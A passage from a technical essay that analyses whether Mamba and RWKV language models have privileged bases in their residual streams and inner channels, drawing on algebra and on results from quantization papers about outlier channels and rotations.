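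$$W'(I-M')\,Q = W(I-M), \qquad W'M'Q = WM.$$

Adding the two equations gives $W'Q = W$, so $W' = WQ^{\top}$, the same correction that works for Mamba's input projection. Substituting this into the second equation gives $WQ^{\top}M'Q = WM$. The key projection is a square matrix, and if it is invertible we can cancel it:

$$Q^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu')\,Q = \mathrm{diag}(\mu).$$

Multiplying by $Q$ from the left and comparing entries gives $\mu'_i\,Q_{ij} = Q_{ij}\,\mu_j$. Row $i$ of $Q$ can therefore combine coordinates $j$ and $l$ only if $\mu_j = \mu_l$. If all the mixing weights differ, $Q$ can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. RWKV's LayerNorm subtracts the mean over all coordinates, which rules out flipping individual signs unless earlier weights perform the subtraction. By the architectural definition, RWKV's residual stream has a privileged basis, unlike Mamba's.

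Exact ties between coordinates are unlikely, because two coordinates can mix only if their weights agree in every mixing vector of every layer. The smallest released RWKV-7 model has 12 layers with seven vectors each, so 84 pairs of weights would have to match. Near ties matter more. Rotating two coordinates with weights 0.2 and 0.8 by 45 degrees turns the diagonal matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

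and token shift has no place for the off-diagonal entries. With weights of 0.50 and 0.52, these entries would have a magnitude of only 0.01, and leaving them out would hardly matter. How strongly token shift restricts the basis in practice therefore depends on how widely the trained weights spread. Peng and colleagues publish the trained ranges of several other per-channel parameters, but not of these.

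The restriction also depends on how RWKV stores its weights. Token shift and the projection together are a linear function of two vectors, with matrices $W(I-M)$ and $WM$. A program that stored both matrices in full could absorb any rotation, but it would need twice as many weights. In this respect, token shift is more like Mamba-1's diagonal decay than like ReLU.

### A gate that writes straight into the stream

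Versions 4 to 6 contain a stronger constraint, for which storing more matrices would not help. Their channel mixing, as *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) writes it, produces

$$o_t = \sigma(r'_t) * \big(W'_v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k'_t)^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $r'_t$ is a second receptance. The block adds $o_t$ to the residual stream. Unlike in Mamba, where $W_{\text{out}}$ comes after the gate, nothing follows the gate here, so each of its coordinates scales the update to one coordinate of the stream. The proof that an elementwise product forbids mixing therefore applies to the residual stream itself.

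Peng and colleagues removed this gate in version 7, mainly for speed, leaving token shift to fix the stream's axes. But the four RWKV-7 models in their multilingual "World" series started from version 5 or 6 checkpoints, so some of their use of coordinates may come from training with the gate. The three models trained on the Pile, an English-focused text collection, started from scratch, so they would be better for testing the effect of token shift alone.

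### Gates and decay inside the sub-blocks

The inner coordinates of RWKV are also privileged, mostly for the same reasons as Mamba's. In channel mixing, the squared ReLU allows hidden coordinates to be reordered and scaled by positive factors. Scaling a coordinate by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^2$, which the next matrix can undo. Version 7 drops the receptance gate, so its channel mixing is an ordinary two-layer MLP preceded by token shift. This MLP has four times as many hidden coordinates as the stream has, and they are privileged in the same way as transformer neurons.

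In RWKV-4's time mixing, each channel weights past tokens by its own exponentials $e^{k}$ and decay. A combination of two channels would need two different weighted averages, so the operation does not keep the same form in a basis that mixes channels. The sigmoid on the receptance also imposes this restriction.

From version 5 on, the two axes of the memory matrix have to be treated separately. Each key coordinate has its own decay, so a change of basis cannot mix key coordinates with different decays. The same is true in Mamba-1. Versions 5 and 6, like Mamba-1, still allow single coordinates to be rescaled, since the receptance can compensate for a larger key. In version 7, the removal key must have unit length, which rules out this rescaling but still allows sign flips. The removal term does not make mixing possible, because $w_t$ and $a_t$ both act on the key coordinates one by one.

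The recurrence treats all value coordinates alike and would let them mix freely, but an elementwise gate just before the output projection prevents this. RWKV-7 adds another restriction by blending each layer's values with those of the first layer, coordinate by coordinate. Any reordering of its value coordinates therefore has to be the same in every layer, whereas Mamba's inner channels can be reordered differently in each layer.

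Models seem to benefit from separate decays for different coordinates. Peng and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 768 residual coordinates on 1.6 billion tokens and removed one architectural feature at a time. Replacing the vector of decays with a single number raised the validation loss from 2.541 to 2.609, while the three other changes raised it to between 2.560 and 2.591. This suggests that different coordinates retain content for different lengths of time, but it is not evidence that any one coordinate has a readable meaning.

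Individual state coordinates are also harder to study in version 7 than in a model with a diagonal recurrence. The removal step mixes content between key coordinates, so deleting one coordinate changes the contents of the others at later tokens.

### Rotations that the weights cannot absorb

Engineers who tried to compress RWKV met the same restrictions. QuaRot, a quantization method for transformers, rotates activations to spread large values across coordinates and, where possible, folds the rotations into neighboring weights. *RWKVQuant* (2025) reports that token shift, the sigmoid and the exponential prevent this folding in RWKV. The model then has to apply rotations as it runs, which increases computation in RWKV-7 by more than 99%.

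This result confirms the algebra but does not show that trained features line up with the coordinates. A better test would be to check whether the original axes contain outliers that a rotation removes. *RWKVQuant* compares QuaRot with plain rounding to the nearest level, at an average of 3.25 bits per weight. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks.

| Model | Unquantized | Plain rounding | QuaRot |
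|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7, 0.1B | 43.02% | 36.22% | 34.53% |
| RWKV-7, 0.5B | 48.67% | 39.99% | 40.17% |
| RWKV-7, 1.47B | 55.08% | 45.46% | 50.81% |
| RWKV-6, 1B | 54.39% | 49.84% | 45.02% |
| RWKV-6, 3B | 58.32% | 54.17% | 48.24% |
| RWKV-6, 7B | 61.69% | 58.34% | 54.29% |
| RWKV-6, 14B | 63.65% | 61.16% | 54.76% |

Rotation worsened results for every RWKV-6 model and for the smallest RWKV-7. It clearly helped only the largest RWKV-7, and at 3.5 bits that advantage shrank to 51.98% against 51.74%. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, QuaRot's accuracy was slightly higher, but its LAMBADA perplexity was worse, at 76.89 against 57.11.

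The comparison rounded only the weights and kept the activations at full precision, so it can't rule out outlier channels in RWKV-6. Since $Wx = (WQ^{\top})(Qx)$, the rotation changes nothing until $WQ^{\top}$ is rounded, and the result then depends mostly on whether the rotated weights are easier to round than the original ones. An activation channel a hundred times larger than the others would not widen any rounding range in this test.

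RWKV's weight distribution may explain why rotation did harm. By the criterion in *RWKVQuant*, about 60% of RWKV's layers have weights uniform enough to suit evenly spaced quantization levels, compared with about 10% in LLaMA, a family of transformers. Rotation makes each new weight a sum of many old ones with random signs, which tends to turn a uniform distribution into a Gaussian. Uniform weights with a standard deviation of 1 never exceed 1.73 in magnitude, while the largest of 64 Gaussian weights with the same standard deviation is typically around 2.6. The levels must then be about 1.5 times as far apart to cover the wider range. But this would not explain the gain for the largest RWKV-7 model.

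*RWKVQuant* also remarks in passing that the inputs to RWKV's elementwise multiplications, including those in the token shift on the residual stream, are approximately normally distributed. If this held for every coordinate, it would be evidence against the idea that many coordinates carry a single sparse feature, since such a coordinate should usually be near zero and occasionally large. But a plot that pools many coordinates can look normal even when a few of them behave differently. *RWKVQuant* also clips outliers before averaging the activations over samples, because they would distort the average. The paper does not report whether these outliers recur in the same channels.

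The architecture doesn't imply any particular shape for this distribution. Token shift makes it matter which coordinate a feature occupies. For example, training could place features whose previous value is useful on coordinates with a large $\mu_i$, but those features could still have moderate, roughly normal values.

### Missing measurements and the closest substitute

No published study seems to have counted outlier channels in RWKV's residual stream or measured its kurtosis, which would show heavy tails along the axes. The nearest evidence comes from *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the part that moves information between tokens. One variant combines a decay for each key coordinate with the delta rule, so its memory is similar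 to RWKV-7's.

The softmax attention models developed one dominant residual channel, with nearly the same value at every token and in every layer. Recurrent models with decay had weaker outliers. Across the whole set, models with higher kurtosis in the residual stream lost more from 4-bit quantization. The table shows how much perplexity rose when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits. All five models normalize their queries and keys.

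| How the model combines tokens | No rotation | Residual stream rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 92.3% | 37.8% |
| Recurrence without decay | 111.4% | 48.1% |
| One decay per head | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| One decay per key coordinate | 45.0% | 32.6% |
| One decay per key coordinate, delta rule and write gate | 47.8% | 37.0% |

This comparison includes the activations, unlike the one in *RWKVQuant*, so it is relevant to outlier channels. Rotating the residual stream removed about three fifths of the damage in the softmax model but only about a quarter in the two models with a decay per key coordinate. A smaller share of the damage in those two models therefore comes from large residual coordinates.

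Nazari and colleagues also tried replacing the dominant channel with its average, a control that Pierro and Abreu's test on Mamba lacked. In the softmax model, setting the channel to zero where it enters the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.66 to 76.61, but replacing it with its average raised perplexity only to 16.08, so the model relied on the channel's average value and very little on its variation. In the variant closest to RWKV-7, perplexity rose from 16.55 to 18.19 with zero and to 16.83 with the average. They suggest that decay already lets a model concentrate on some tokens, so it has less need for such a channel, but leave this hypothesis to future work.

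These models apply a short convolution after the projections, as Mamba does, and have no token shift. Their results therefore suggest that RWKV's kind of memory does not by itself produce strong outliers, but they don't show what happens when the architecture also fixes the stream's axes. Token shift is unlikely to cause this kind of outlier, because it leaves a constant channel unchanged. If $x_{t-1,i} = x_{t,i}$, the blend has the same value whatever $\mu_i$ is. The optimizer could still produce one, since Peng and colleagues trained RWKV-7 with AdamW. Training one of Nazari and colleagues' models with and without token shift would separate the effect of token shift from that of the optimizer.

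### Large entries in RWKV's memory

Peng and colleagues examined the memory matrices of 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV models, versions 5, 6 and 7, on ten book excerpts of at least 8192 tokens. The matrices in versions 5 and 6 constantly contained entries in the thousands. In version 7, entries stayed around 1 in size, and Peng and colleagues describe them as free of outliers.

That description holds only in comparison with the older versions. *SANE* (Lin, Xu et al., 2026) examined a 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model and found that most state entries were below 0.1 within the training length of 4096 tokens, while a small fraction reached 10 to 20. Like the large rows and columns in Mamba-2's state, these isolated entries suggest that the contents line up with the state's axes, but neither study tested this with a random rotation.

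The sizes are also easier to interpret in version 7 than in versions 5 and 6, because the unit-length removal key fixes the scale of each key coordinate.

On much longer inputs, the few large entries grow while the rest stay small. Lin and colleagues found large values concentrated in a few layers and heads after 528,000 tokens, values above 100 by 10 million tokens, and numerical overflow near 20 million. Their explanation is that decay keeps entries small when they are rarely written to, but entries that are written to often can grow faster than they decay.

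The proposed remedy replaces the state with $\tau\tanh(S/\tau)$ after every 16 tokens, where each head computes its threshold $\tau$ from the input. Models fine-tuned with thresholds that started near 3 did about as well as the original on 11 short reasoning benchmarks, although the largest state entries had been far above 3. The exact size of those entries therefore seems to matter little on short inputs. Thresholds that started near 2.4 or lower reduced accuracy. The remedy also makes the state's axes more strongly privileged, because it applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the state, which neither RWKV-7 nor Mamba does.

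## Outlier channels inside the block

Before rounding Mamba's activations, engineers often rotate, rescale or reorder them so that no coordinate is far larger than the rest. These methods also test which changes of basis the model allows. The linear layer that receives a transformed vector can always absorb the inverse transformation into its weights. If earlier weights can also produce the transformed vector directly, the transformation folds into the stored weights and adds no computation when the model runs, so it is a function-preserving change of basis. If an elementwise operation prevents this, the program has to apply the transformation at every token, as happened with the rotations in RWKV.

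A successful fold proves that the symmetry exists, because the new weights can be inspected. A run-time step is weaker evidence that the symmetry is absent, since the designer may have missed a fold or had other reasons to avoid it. In Mamba, however, both folds and run-time steps occur where the algebra predicts.

### Which transformations fold

*Quamba2* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines three transformations to compress Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Two of them use Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and whose rows are perpendicular. After rescaling, such a matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that spreads a single large coordinate evenly over all coordinates.

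The first transformation multiplies the output side of $W_{\text{out}}$ and the input side of $W_{\text{in}}$ by Hadamard matrices, which is how a rotation of the residual stream is folded into stored weights. The second sorts the inner channels by size, reordering the input projection, convolution filters, normalization weights and output projection to match before the model runs. The third rotates the inner channels just before $W_{\text{out}}$. $W_{\text{out}}$ absorbs the inverse, but the gate prevents any earlier weight from absorbing the rotation, so the program computes it at every token. Changing only the stored weights can therefore reorder the inner channels but not mix them, which is consistent with the earlier proof.

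Rotating $x$, the input to the memory, is harder still, because the convolution and SiLU produce it channel by channel and the scan (the recurrence together with its readout) also treats each channel separately. *Quamba* (Chiang, Chang et al., 2025) adapted QuaRot to Mamba-1, which required rotating $x$, rounding it and rotating it back before the scan. On an A5000 graphics processor, the resulting 8-bit model with 2.8 billion parameters took 10.46 milliseconds per token, compared with 9.86 for the 16-bit original. The paper's own method, which leaves $x$ unrotated, took 8.12.

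Xu and colleagues wanted to even out the sizes of the inner channels before rotating them. In transformers, neighboring weights can usually absorb the scale factors, but SiLU prevents this in Mamba. They therefore replaced the SiLU on the gate with a function that has an extra parameter $s$ for each channel:

$$\text{S-SiLU}(v, s) = v\,\sigma(sv), \qquad \text{S-SiLU}(v/s,\, s) = \frac{v}{s}\,\sigma(v) = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(v)}{s} .$$

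Dividing a channel's gate weights by $s$ now divides its gated output by $s$, and multiplying the channel's weights in $W_{\text{out}}$ by $s$ reverses this. The model's outputs stay the same, but the new model has to store scale factors that the original architecture doesn't include. For Mamba-2.8B, they add about 329,000 parameters, or 0.01% of the total.

The state coordinates of Mamba-1 need no such modification, because $W_B$ and $W_C$ can absorb their scale factors. Xu and colleagues adjust the decay at the first token, but this matters only if the memory does not start empty. They also fold a rotation into the two matrices on either side of the narrow vector from which the block computes its step sizes. This vector has no privileged basis, because the maps on both sides of it are linear.

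| Transformation | Where it goes | Can the weights absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream | $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the two ends of the model | Yes |
| Rotating the narrow vector behind $\Delta$ | $W_{\text{down}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ | Yes |
| Rescaling Mamba-1's state coordinates | $W_B$ and $W_C$ | Yes |
| Reordering the inner channels | All weights attached to each channel | Yes |
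| Rescaling the gated output per channel | Gate weights and $W_{\text{out}}$ | Only with a modified SiLU |
| Rotating the gated output | Run time, with the inverse in $W_{\text{out}}$ | No |
| Rotating $x$ | Run time, in both directions | No |

### Large values in the scan output

In Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Chiang and colleagues found values of 100 or more in the scan output $y$, while the values of $x$ were typically below 10. The outliers in $y$ were larger in layers closer to the model's output. Pierro and Abreu had also found outliers at the output projection, whose input is the gated version of $y$.

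With 8 bits, one scale for the whole tensor and a maximum of 100, the rounding levels are about 0.79 apart, so any value smaller than 0.39 becomes zero. A Hadamard rotation over 1536 channels turns a single value of 100 into 1536 values of about 2.6. Chiang and colleagues apply such a rotation before $W_{\text{out}}$. For $x$, they set the range using the 99.999th percentile of its values on 512 sample sentences and clip anything larger. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, with weights and activations at 8 bits.

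| Treatment | Mamba-130m | Mamba-370m | Mamba-1.4b | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 44.7% | 51.6% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| Plain rounding | 37.4% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Clipping $x$ only | 38.7% | 41.9% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| Rotating $y$ only | 41.8% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Both | 43.5% | 49.0% | 58.4% | 62.2% |

The gain from rotating $y$ is evidence of observed alignment, because rotation would hardly change the range if the large values were spread over many channels. The inner channels also have a privileged basis, unlike Mamba's residual stream. However, a few extreme channels could produce the whole gain, as with kurtosis.

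In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Chiang and colleagues found no comparable outliers in the output of self-attention, which also combines information across tokens. The model's outliers were in the hidden layer of the MLP. This appears to conflict with the finding by Nrusimha and colleagues that outlier channels are largely absent from that layer. The two groups may have measured different things, because a plot of raw values does not distinguish outlier channels from extremes on a few tokens.

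The comparison with attention fits the idea that large coordinates develop where an elementwise operation singles out the axes. But the scan and attention differ in many other ways, and the residual stream has outliers even without such an operation.

Rotation sometimes recovers only part of the accuracy lost to quantization. Xu and colleagues tested QuaRot on Vision Mamba (Vim), which reads an image as a sequence of patches. The fine-tuned version of the small model Vim-T classified 78.3% of ImageNet images correctly before quantization, 32.4% with plain rounding, and 57.4% with QuaRot at 8 bits. The version without fine-tuning fell from 76.1% to 59.3% with QuaRot.

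Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to correlations between channels. Suppose two channels always hold the same value $x$. Their variances are equal, but a Hadamard rotation turns $(x, x)$ into $(\sqrt{2}\,x, 0)$, which puts all the variance on one coordinate. They therefore first rotate the data onto its principal axes, which are uncorrelated, and then apply the Hadamard rotation. In the example, the first rotation gives $(\sqrt{2}\,x, 0)$ and the second restores $(x, x)$. With many channels, the two rotations together give every coordinate the same variance on the sample data. A poor result from a Hadamard rotation alone is therefore not evidence that the original axes are meaningful.

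This correction folds into the weights around the residual stream and the narrow vector. It raised the fine-tuned Vim-T from 32.4% to 47.7%, while a plain Hadamard rotation in the same places reached only 33.9%. Rescaling and rotating the tensors inside the block then brought it to 77.8%, so most of the damage in this model came from those tensors. The inner tensors mattered less in the language model Mamba-790m. There, the folded rotations raised average accuracy on five tasks from 44.2% to 51.3%, and treating the inner tensors added only 2 points. The unquantized model scored 54.8%.

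### Does the scan amplify outliers?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the scan itself makes the outliers worse because it repeatedly multiplies by a fixed matrix, so high values grow and low values shrink. This cannot be right as stated. The multipliers are the decays $e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}$, which are all below 1, so repeated multiplication shrinks every stored value. Chiang and colleagues measured the product of successive decay matrices in Mamba-130m and found that it falls with distance, which means recent tokens weigh more than old ones.

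A stored value can still grow because the block adds something new at each token. Suppose the step size, $B$ and $x$ stay constant. The state then settles where each new contribution exactly replaces what decay removes:

$$h = e^{\Delta A}h + \Delta B x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = \frac{\Delta}{1 - e^{\Delta A}}\,Bx .$$

The fraction is the steady-state gain. With $\Delta = 0.01$, it is about 1.005 for a state coordinate with $A = -1$ and about 0.068 for one with $A = -16$. After a long constant input, the scan leaves the slow coordinate about 15 times as large as the fast one, but neither is noticeably larger than $Bx$.

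These differences in gain are between state coordinates, whereas an outlier channel requires a difference between channels. When the step size $\Delta$ is small, the gain is close to $1/|A|$ regardless of $\Delta$'s exact value. Every channel starts training with the same values of $A$, so differences in gain alone would not initially make one channel larger than another.

The scan does favor channels whose input is steady. If $Bx$ varies independently around zero from token to token, with standard deviation $\varsigma$, the contributions partly cancel and the state has standard deviation

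$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1 - e^{2\Delta A}}}\;\varsigma .$$

For $\Delta = 0.01$ and $A = -1$, the factor is 0.071. A constant input of the same size has a gain of 1.005, so it produces a state about 14 times as large. Two channels with equally large inputs can therefore have states of very different sizes if $Bx$ keeps its sign in one and fluctuates in the other.

At the default values of $A$ and a step size of 0.01, the gains of all 16 state coordinates add up to about 3.5. Even with a constant $x$ of 10, the products $B_n C_n$ would have to be around 3 for the memory to contribute 100 to $y$. Values of 100 in $y$ when $x$ is below 10 would therefore also require large entries in $B$ and $C$, a large direct weight $s_d$, or values of $A$ that training has moved closer to zero.

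A large step size could also produce an outlier channel. At $\Delta = 5$ and $A = -1$, the gain is about 5, although the memory keeps less than 1% of its old content at each token. The increase comes from the factor $\Delta$ in the write, not from repeated multiplication. With the longer formula that Gu and Dao give, the gain would be exactly $1/|A|$ at any step size.

The same reasoning gives a bound on accumulated rounding error. If each error in $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the write multiplies it by at most $b$, and the decay never exceeds $a < 1$, then the error in the state is at most $\epsilon b/(1-a)$. Chiang and colleagues prove a bound of this form but still find the output very sensitive to errors in $x$. They suspect this is because the block also computes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from $x$, a dependence the bound does not cover.

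More recent measurements on Mamba-2 are consistent with unequal accumulation. In *SSDi8*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026) multiply each token's $x$ by its step size and by the decay remaining until the end of its chunk, a run of tokens processed together. In the layer they plot, most of these products were close to zero and a few were large. The decay can be folded into $x$ because a Mamba-2 head has a single decay. In Mamba-1, each state coordinate would need its own copy of $x$.

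### Do the same channels stay large?

In Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters, Chiang and colleagues sorted the channels of $x$ by their largest values on sample data, and in the last block the order still held on new input. If the large channels changed with every text, we could infer little about a channel's role in the model from its size. The channels that were large in $x$ were also large at the scan's output. The scan never moves content between channels, but that doesn't guarantee this result, since $B$ and $C$ could favor different content in different channels.

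They report the same persistence for $B$ and $C$. In this model, each has eight groups of 128 state coordinates, and the same few groups had large values across tokens and texts. In the last block, for example, the sixth group of $B$ was usually active, while the seventh hardly varied in either $B$ or $C$.

These observations come from plots of a single block, but the method's accuracy is broader evidence. Quamba2 divides the sorted heads into four clusters and the channels in each cluster into four more, then fixes a scale for each of the 16 groups in advance. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% on LAMBADA without this grouping and 68.8% with it, compared with 71.2% unquantized. Fixed groups would be unlikely to help this much if the large channels changed from one text to the next. Without the run-time rotation before $W_{\text{out}}$, the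 quantized model failed completely.

Vision models give mixed evidence. *PTQ4VM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that outliers in the input to Vim's output projection appeared in the same few channels for every image. The sizes of the values also varied with position in the sequence, in a similar way across images. But *OuroMamba* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the outlier channels in the third layer of Vim-T differed between the first time step and step 130. Its method therefore searches for outliers while the model runs, stores them at 8 bits and rounds the rest to 4.

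A detail of that method also supports their claim for layers other than the one plotted. The program keeps a list of outlier channels and empties it every 10 steps. When they didn't empty it, the list grew so long that the quantized model ran more slowly than the 16-bit original. If the outliers were always in the same channels, the list would have stopped growing early on.

The two results probably concern different quantities. The plots by Ramachandran and colleagues show the decay $e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}$ and the write strength $\Delta_d B_n$. All channels share $B$, and $A$ is fixed after training, so only the step size $\Delta_d$ can change which channels are large in these plots. When the largest channels change, different channels are writing or forgetting, but $x$ and $y$ can still keep the same large channels throughout.

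An outlier in the decay also differs from an outlier in $y$, because no decay can exceed 1. A channel's decay stands out only when the channel retains its state while the others lose theirs.

With weights and most activations at 4 bits, Vim-S reached 75.93% accuracy with this method and 69.60% with PTQ4VM, compared with 81.60% before quantization. But this method uses 8 bits for outliers, and PTQ4VM leaves the activations inside the scan unquantized, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking outliers or show how much their movement matters.

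In Mamba-2, part of the unevenness lies between heads. Kim and colleagues found that the range of $x$ differs by up to a factor of five from head to head in models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The pattern was not apparent when they plotted all channels in a single row. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, they quantized one part after another with a single scale per tensor:

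| Parts quantized | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Input projection | 63.6% |
| Input projection and scan | 58.4% |
| Input projection, scan and output projection | 54.6% |

The full method, SSDi8, uses separate scales along the axes where sizes differ and reached 62.7%, compared with 62.1% for Quamba2. On LAMBADA, rotating only the projections left the model at 51.2%, and suitable scales inside the scan raised it to 67.2%. These scales are also fixed in advance, so the result is further evidence that differences in size persist across texts.

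Kim and colleagues describe sizes as fairly even across state coordinates, whereas Chen and colleagues found a few large rows in the state of a smaller Mamba-2 model. The results may differ because the models do, or because unevenness that hardly matters at 8 bits becomes a serious problem at 4 bits. Persistent channel sizes are therefore better established than persistent sizes of state coordinates.

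### What the size of a channel leaves open

Adjusting the weights cannot freely rescale individual inner channels, so the channels' relative sizes are part of how the trained model computes its function. They are therefore more informative than the raw sizes of Mamba-1's state coordinates, which are arbitrary. But a channel's contribution to the residual stream also depends on its column in $W_{\text{out}}$. For example, a value of 100 multiplied by weights of 0.001 changes the stream less than a value of 1 multiplied by weights of 0.5.

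Small values can also matter more than large ones. Cho and colleagues found that Vim's class token, an extra vector it uses to classify the image, has much smaller values than the vectors for the image patches. Rounding the inputs and weights of the linear layers to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of Vim-Ti from 76.1% to 57.8%. Keeping only the class token at 16 bits brought it back to 73.6%. Most of the loss came from the large values making the rounding too coarse for the class token.

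The largest values matter too. When Chiang and colleagues clipped the top 1% of values in $x$, Mamba-130m scored 10.8% on LAMBADA, compared with 40.6% when they clipped only the top 0.001%. The exact size of these values seems to matter much less, since rounding $x$ to powers of two kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model at 67.51%, the same as without quantization. *Quamba-SE* (Chen and Hemani, 2026) stored the outliers of $x$ coarsely instead of clipping them and raised Mamba-130m's average score across six tasks by 0.22 to 0.83 points. The method also rounds small values more finely, which may account for some of the gain.

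None of these experiments shows what a channel represents. The channels in Quamba2 stay large across inputs, which is evidence against the simplest interpretation, that a large channel detects a particular property of the text. A channel that detects French, for example, should be large on French text and small elsewhere. The Quamba2 channels might instead supply a nearly constant value, like the dominant residual channel that Nazari and colleagues replaced with its average, or they might carry information in smaller variations around a large mean, and a table of maximum values can't show which.

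It is also unclear whether gating causes the outliers. Cho and colleagues point out that VMamba, a vision model without the multiplicative gate, has much smaller activation ranges than Vim, where some values exceed 20,000. With plain 8-bit rounding, VMamba-T kept its full accuracy of 82.6%, while Vim-Ti lost 18.3 points. But VMamba also has a different design, scans the image in more directions and has no class token. LocalVim-T, a relative of Vim that has a gate but no class token, lost only 0.6 points at 8 bits. But at 6 bits, LocalVim-T lost 14 points and VMamba-T lost 1. The gate may contribute to the outliers, but the class token accounts for much of the difference at 8 bits.

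The measurements of language models cannot settle the question either. Chiang and colleagues omit the gate from their notation when they discuss $y$, so it is unclear whether the large values they plot arise before or after the multiplication. Recording $y$ before and after the multiplication in a trained model would show whether the gate directly enlarges particular channels. Measuring how the gate influences what the weights learn would require training two models that differ only in whether they have the gate.

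## How a Mamba channel differs from a transformer neuron

Gu and Dao designed the Mamba block by adding a memory to one of the two branches of a gated MLP, a feed-forward block that contains an elementwise product. A Mamba channel is therefore closely related to a neuron in such an MLP, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Universality* that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a channel writes to the residual stream in the same way as a neuron but reads and computes quite different things.

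### Gated neurons

In an ordinary MLP, a neuron multiplies the normalized residual vector $u$ by one weight vector and applies GELU or a similar function to the result. A gated neuron has two such weight vectors. In the most common version, SwiGLU, the activation of neuron $k$ is

$$a_k = (w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot u)\;\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_k \cdot u),$$

and the block adds $a_k$ times column $k$ of its output matrix to the residual stream. For a Mamba channel, the corresponding number is

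$$o_d = y_d\;\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_d \cdot u),$$

which the block multiplies by column $d$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each unit therefore contributes one number per token, always along the same direction. If we removed the convolution, the SiLU after it and the memory, $y_d$ would be a linear function of $u$ and the channel would be exactly a SwiGLU neuron.

Gated neurons are a fairer baseline than GELU neurons, because comparing a Mamba channel with a GELU neuron would mix the effects of the gate with those of the memory. Gated neurons are also more representative of current transformers. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, a gated activation.

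How the signs of the outputs compare depends on the choice of baseline. GELU never falls below about $-0.17$, so a GELU neuron can add its output vector strongly but can hardly subtract it. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), a SwiGLU neuron can add or subtract its output vector, depending on the context. We can choose which of its signs to call positive, because negating both $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. In Mamba-1, we can flip the sign of $y$ only for all channels of a block at once.

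The sign of $y_d$ in Mamba also has a different source from the sign of a transformer neuron. The SiLU after the convolution keeps $x_d$ above about $-0.28$, so a large negative $y_d$ has to come from the signs of $B$ and $C$ or from a negative direct weight $s_d$.

### What a channel reads and where its influence goes

A transformer neuron's activation depends only on the residual vector at the current token. Attention may have put information about earlier tokens into that vector, but the neuron has no other access to them. A Mamba channel combines the current vector with those of the three preceding tokens in its convolution and with older content in its 16 state coordinates, so its output can differ between two positions with identical residual vectors.

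This limits what we can learn from a channel's weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of gated neurons in 12 transformers. A neuron strengthens a direction already present in the residual stream when the two vectors point the same way, and weakens it when they point in opposite ways. Strengthening was more common in early-middle layers and weakening in later ones. We could make the same comparison for Mamba's $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, but the results would be harder to interpret because a channel can read a direction at one token and write many tokens later, and the signs of $B$ and $C$ can turn an addition into a subtraction.

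A Mamba-1 channel also affects the other channels in its block, whereas a transformer neuron has no such effect on other neurons in its layer. The block computes $B$, $C$ and the step sizes from all the values in $x$, so each $x_d$ helps determine what the other channels store and read. Setting $x_d$ to zero therefore changes the memory of the whole block, while setting $o_d$ to zero removes only the channel's own contribution to the residual stream. A channel could even matter mainly through $B$ and $C$ while its gated output stayed close to zero.

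Mamba-2 doesn't have this second route, because it computes $B$, $C$ and the step sizes directly from the block's input. Dao and Gu made this change partly so that several processors could share a block with less communication. The change also makes the effect of removing one channel easier to interpret, although the normalization before $W_{\text{out}}$ still links the channels.

### Which activation belongs to a channel

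A neuron has one obvious activation to label. A Mamba-1 channel has at least 21 numbers at every token:

| Quantity | Numbers per channel | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| $x_d$ | 1 | The input from the last four tokens |
| $\Delta_d$ | 1 | How strongly the channel writes and forgets at this token |
| $h[d,n]$ | 16 | The content stored so far |
| $y_d$ | 1 | The content read out at this token, plus the direct contribution of $x_d$ |
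| $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_d)$ | 1 | The gate, which depends only on the current residual vector |
| $o_d$ | 1 | The amount the channel writes to the residual stream |

These quantities can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Take a simplified channel whose two state coordinates hold $(10, -4)$. Suppose $x_d$ is zero and the step size is so small that the memory stays the same over the next two tokens.

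At the first token, $C = (3, -2.5)$ and $z_d = -8$. The readout is $y_d = 30 + 10 = 40$, but the gate is $\mathrm{SiLU}(-8) \approx -0.0027$, so the gated output is about $-0.11$. At the second token, $C = (1, 2)$ and $z_d = 4$. The readout is $y_d = 10 - 8 = 2$, the gate is about 3.93, and the gated output is about 7.9.

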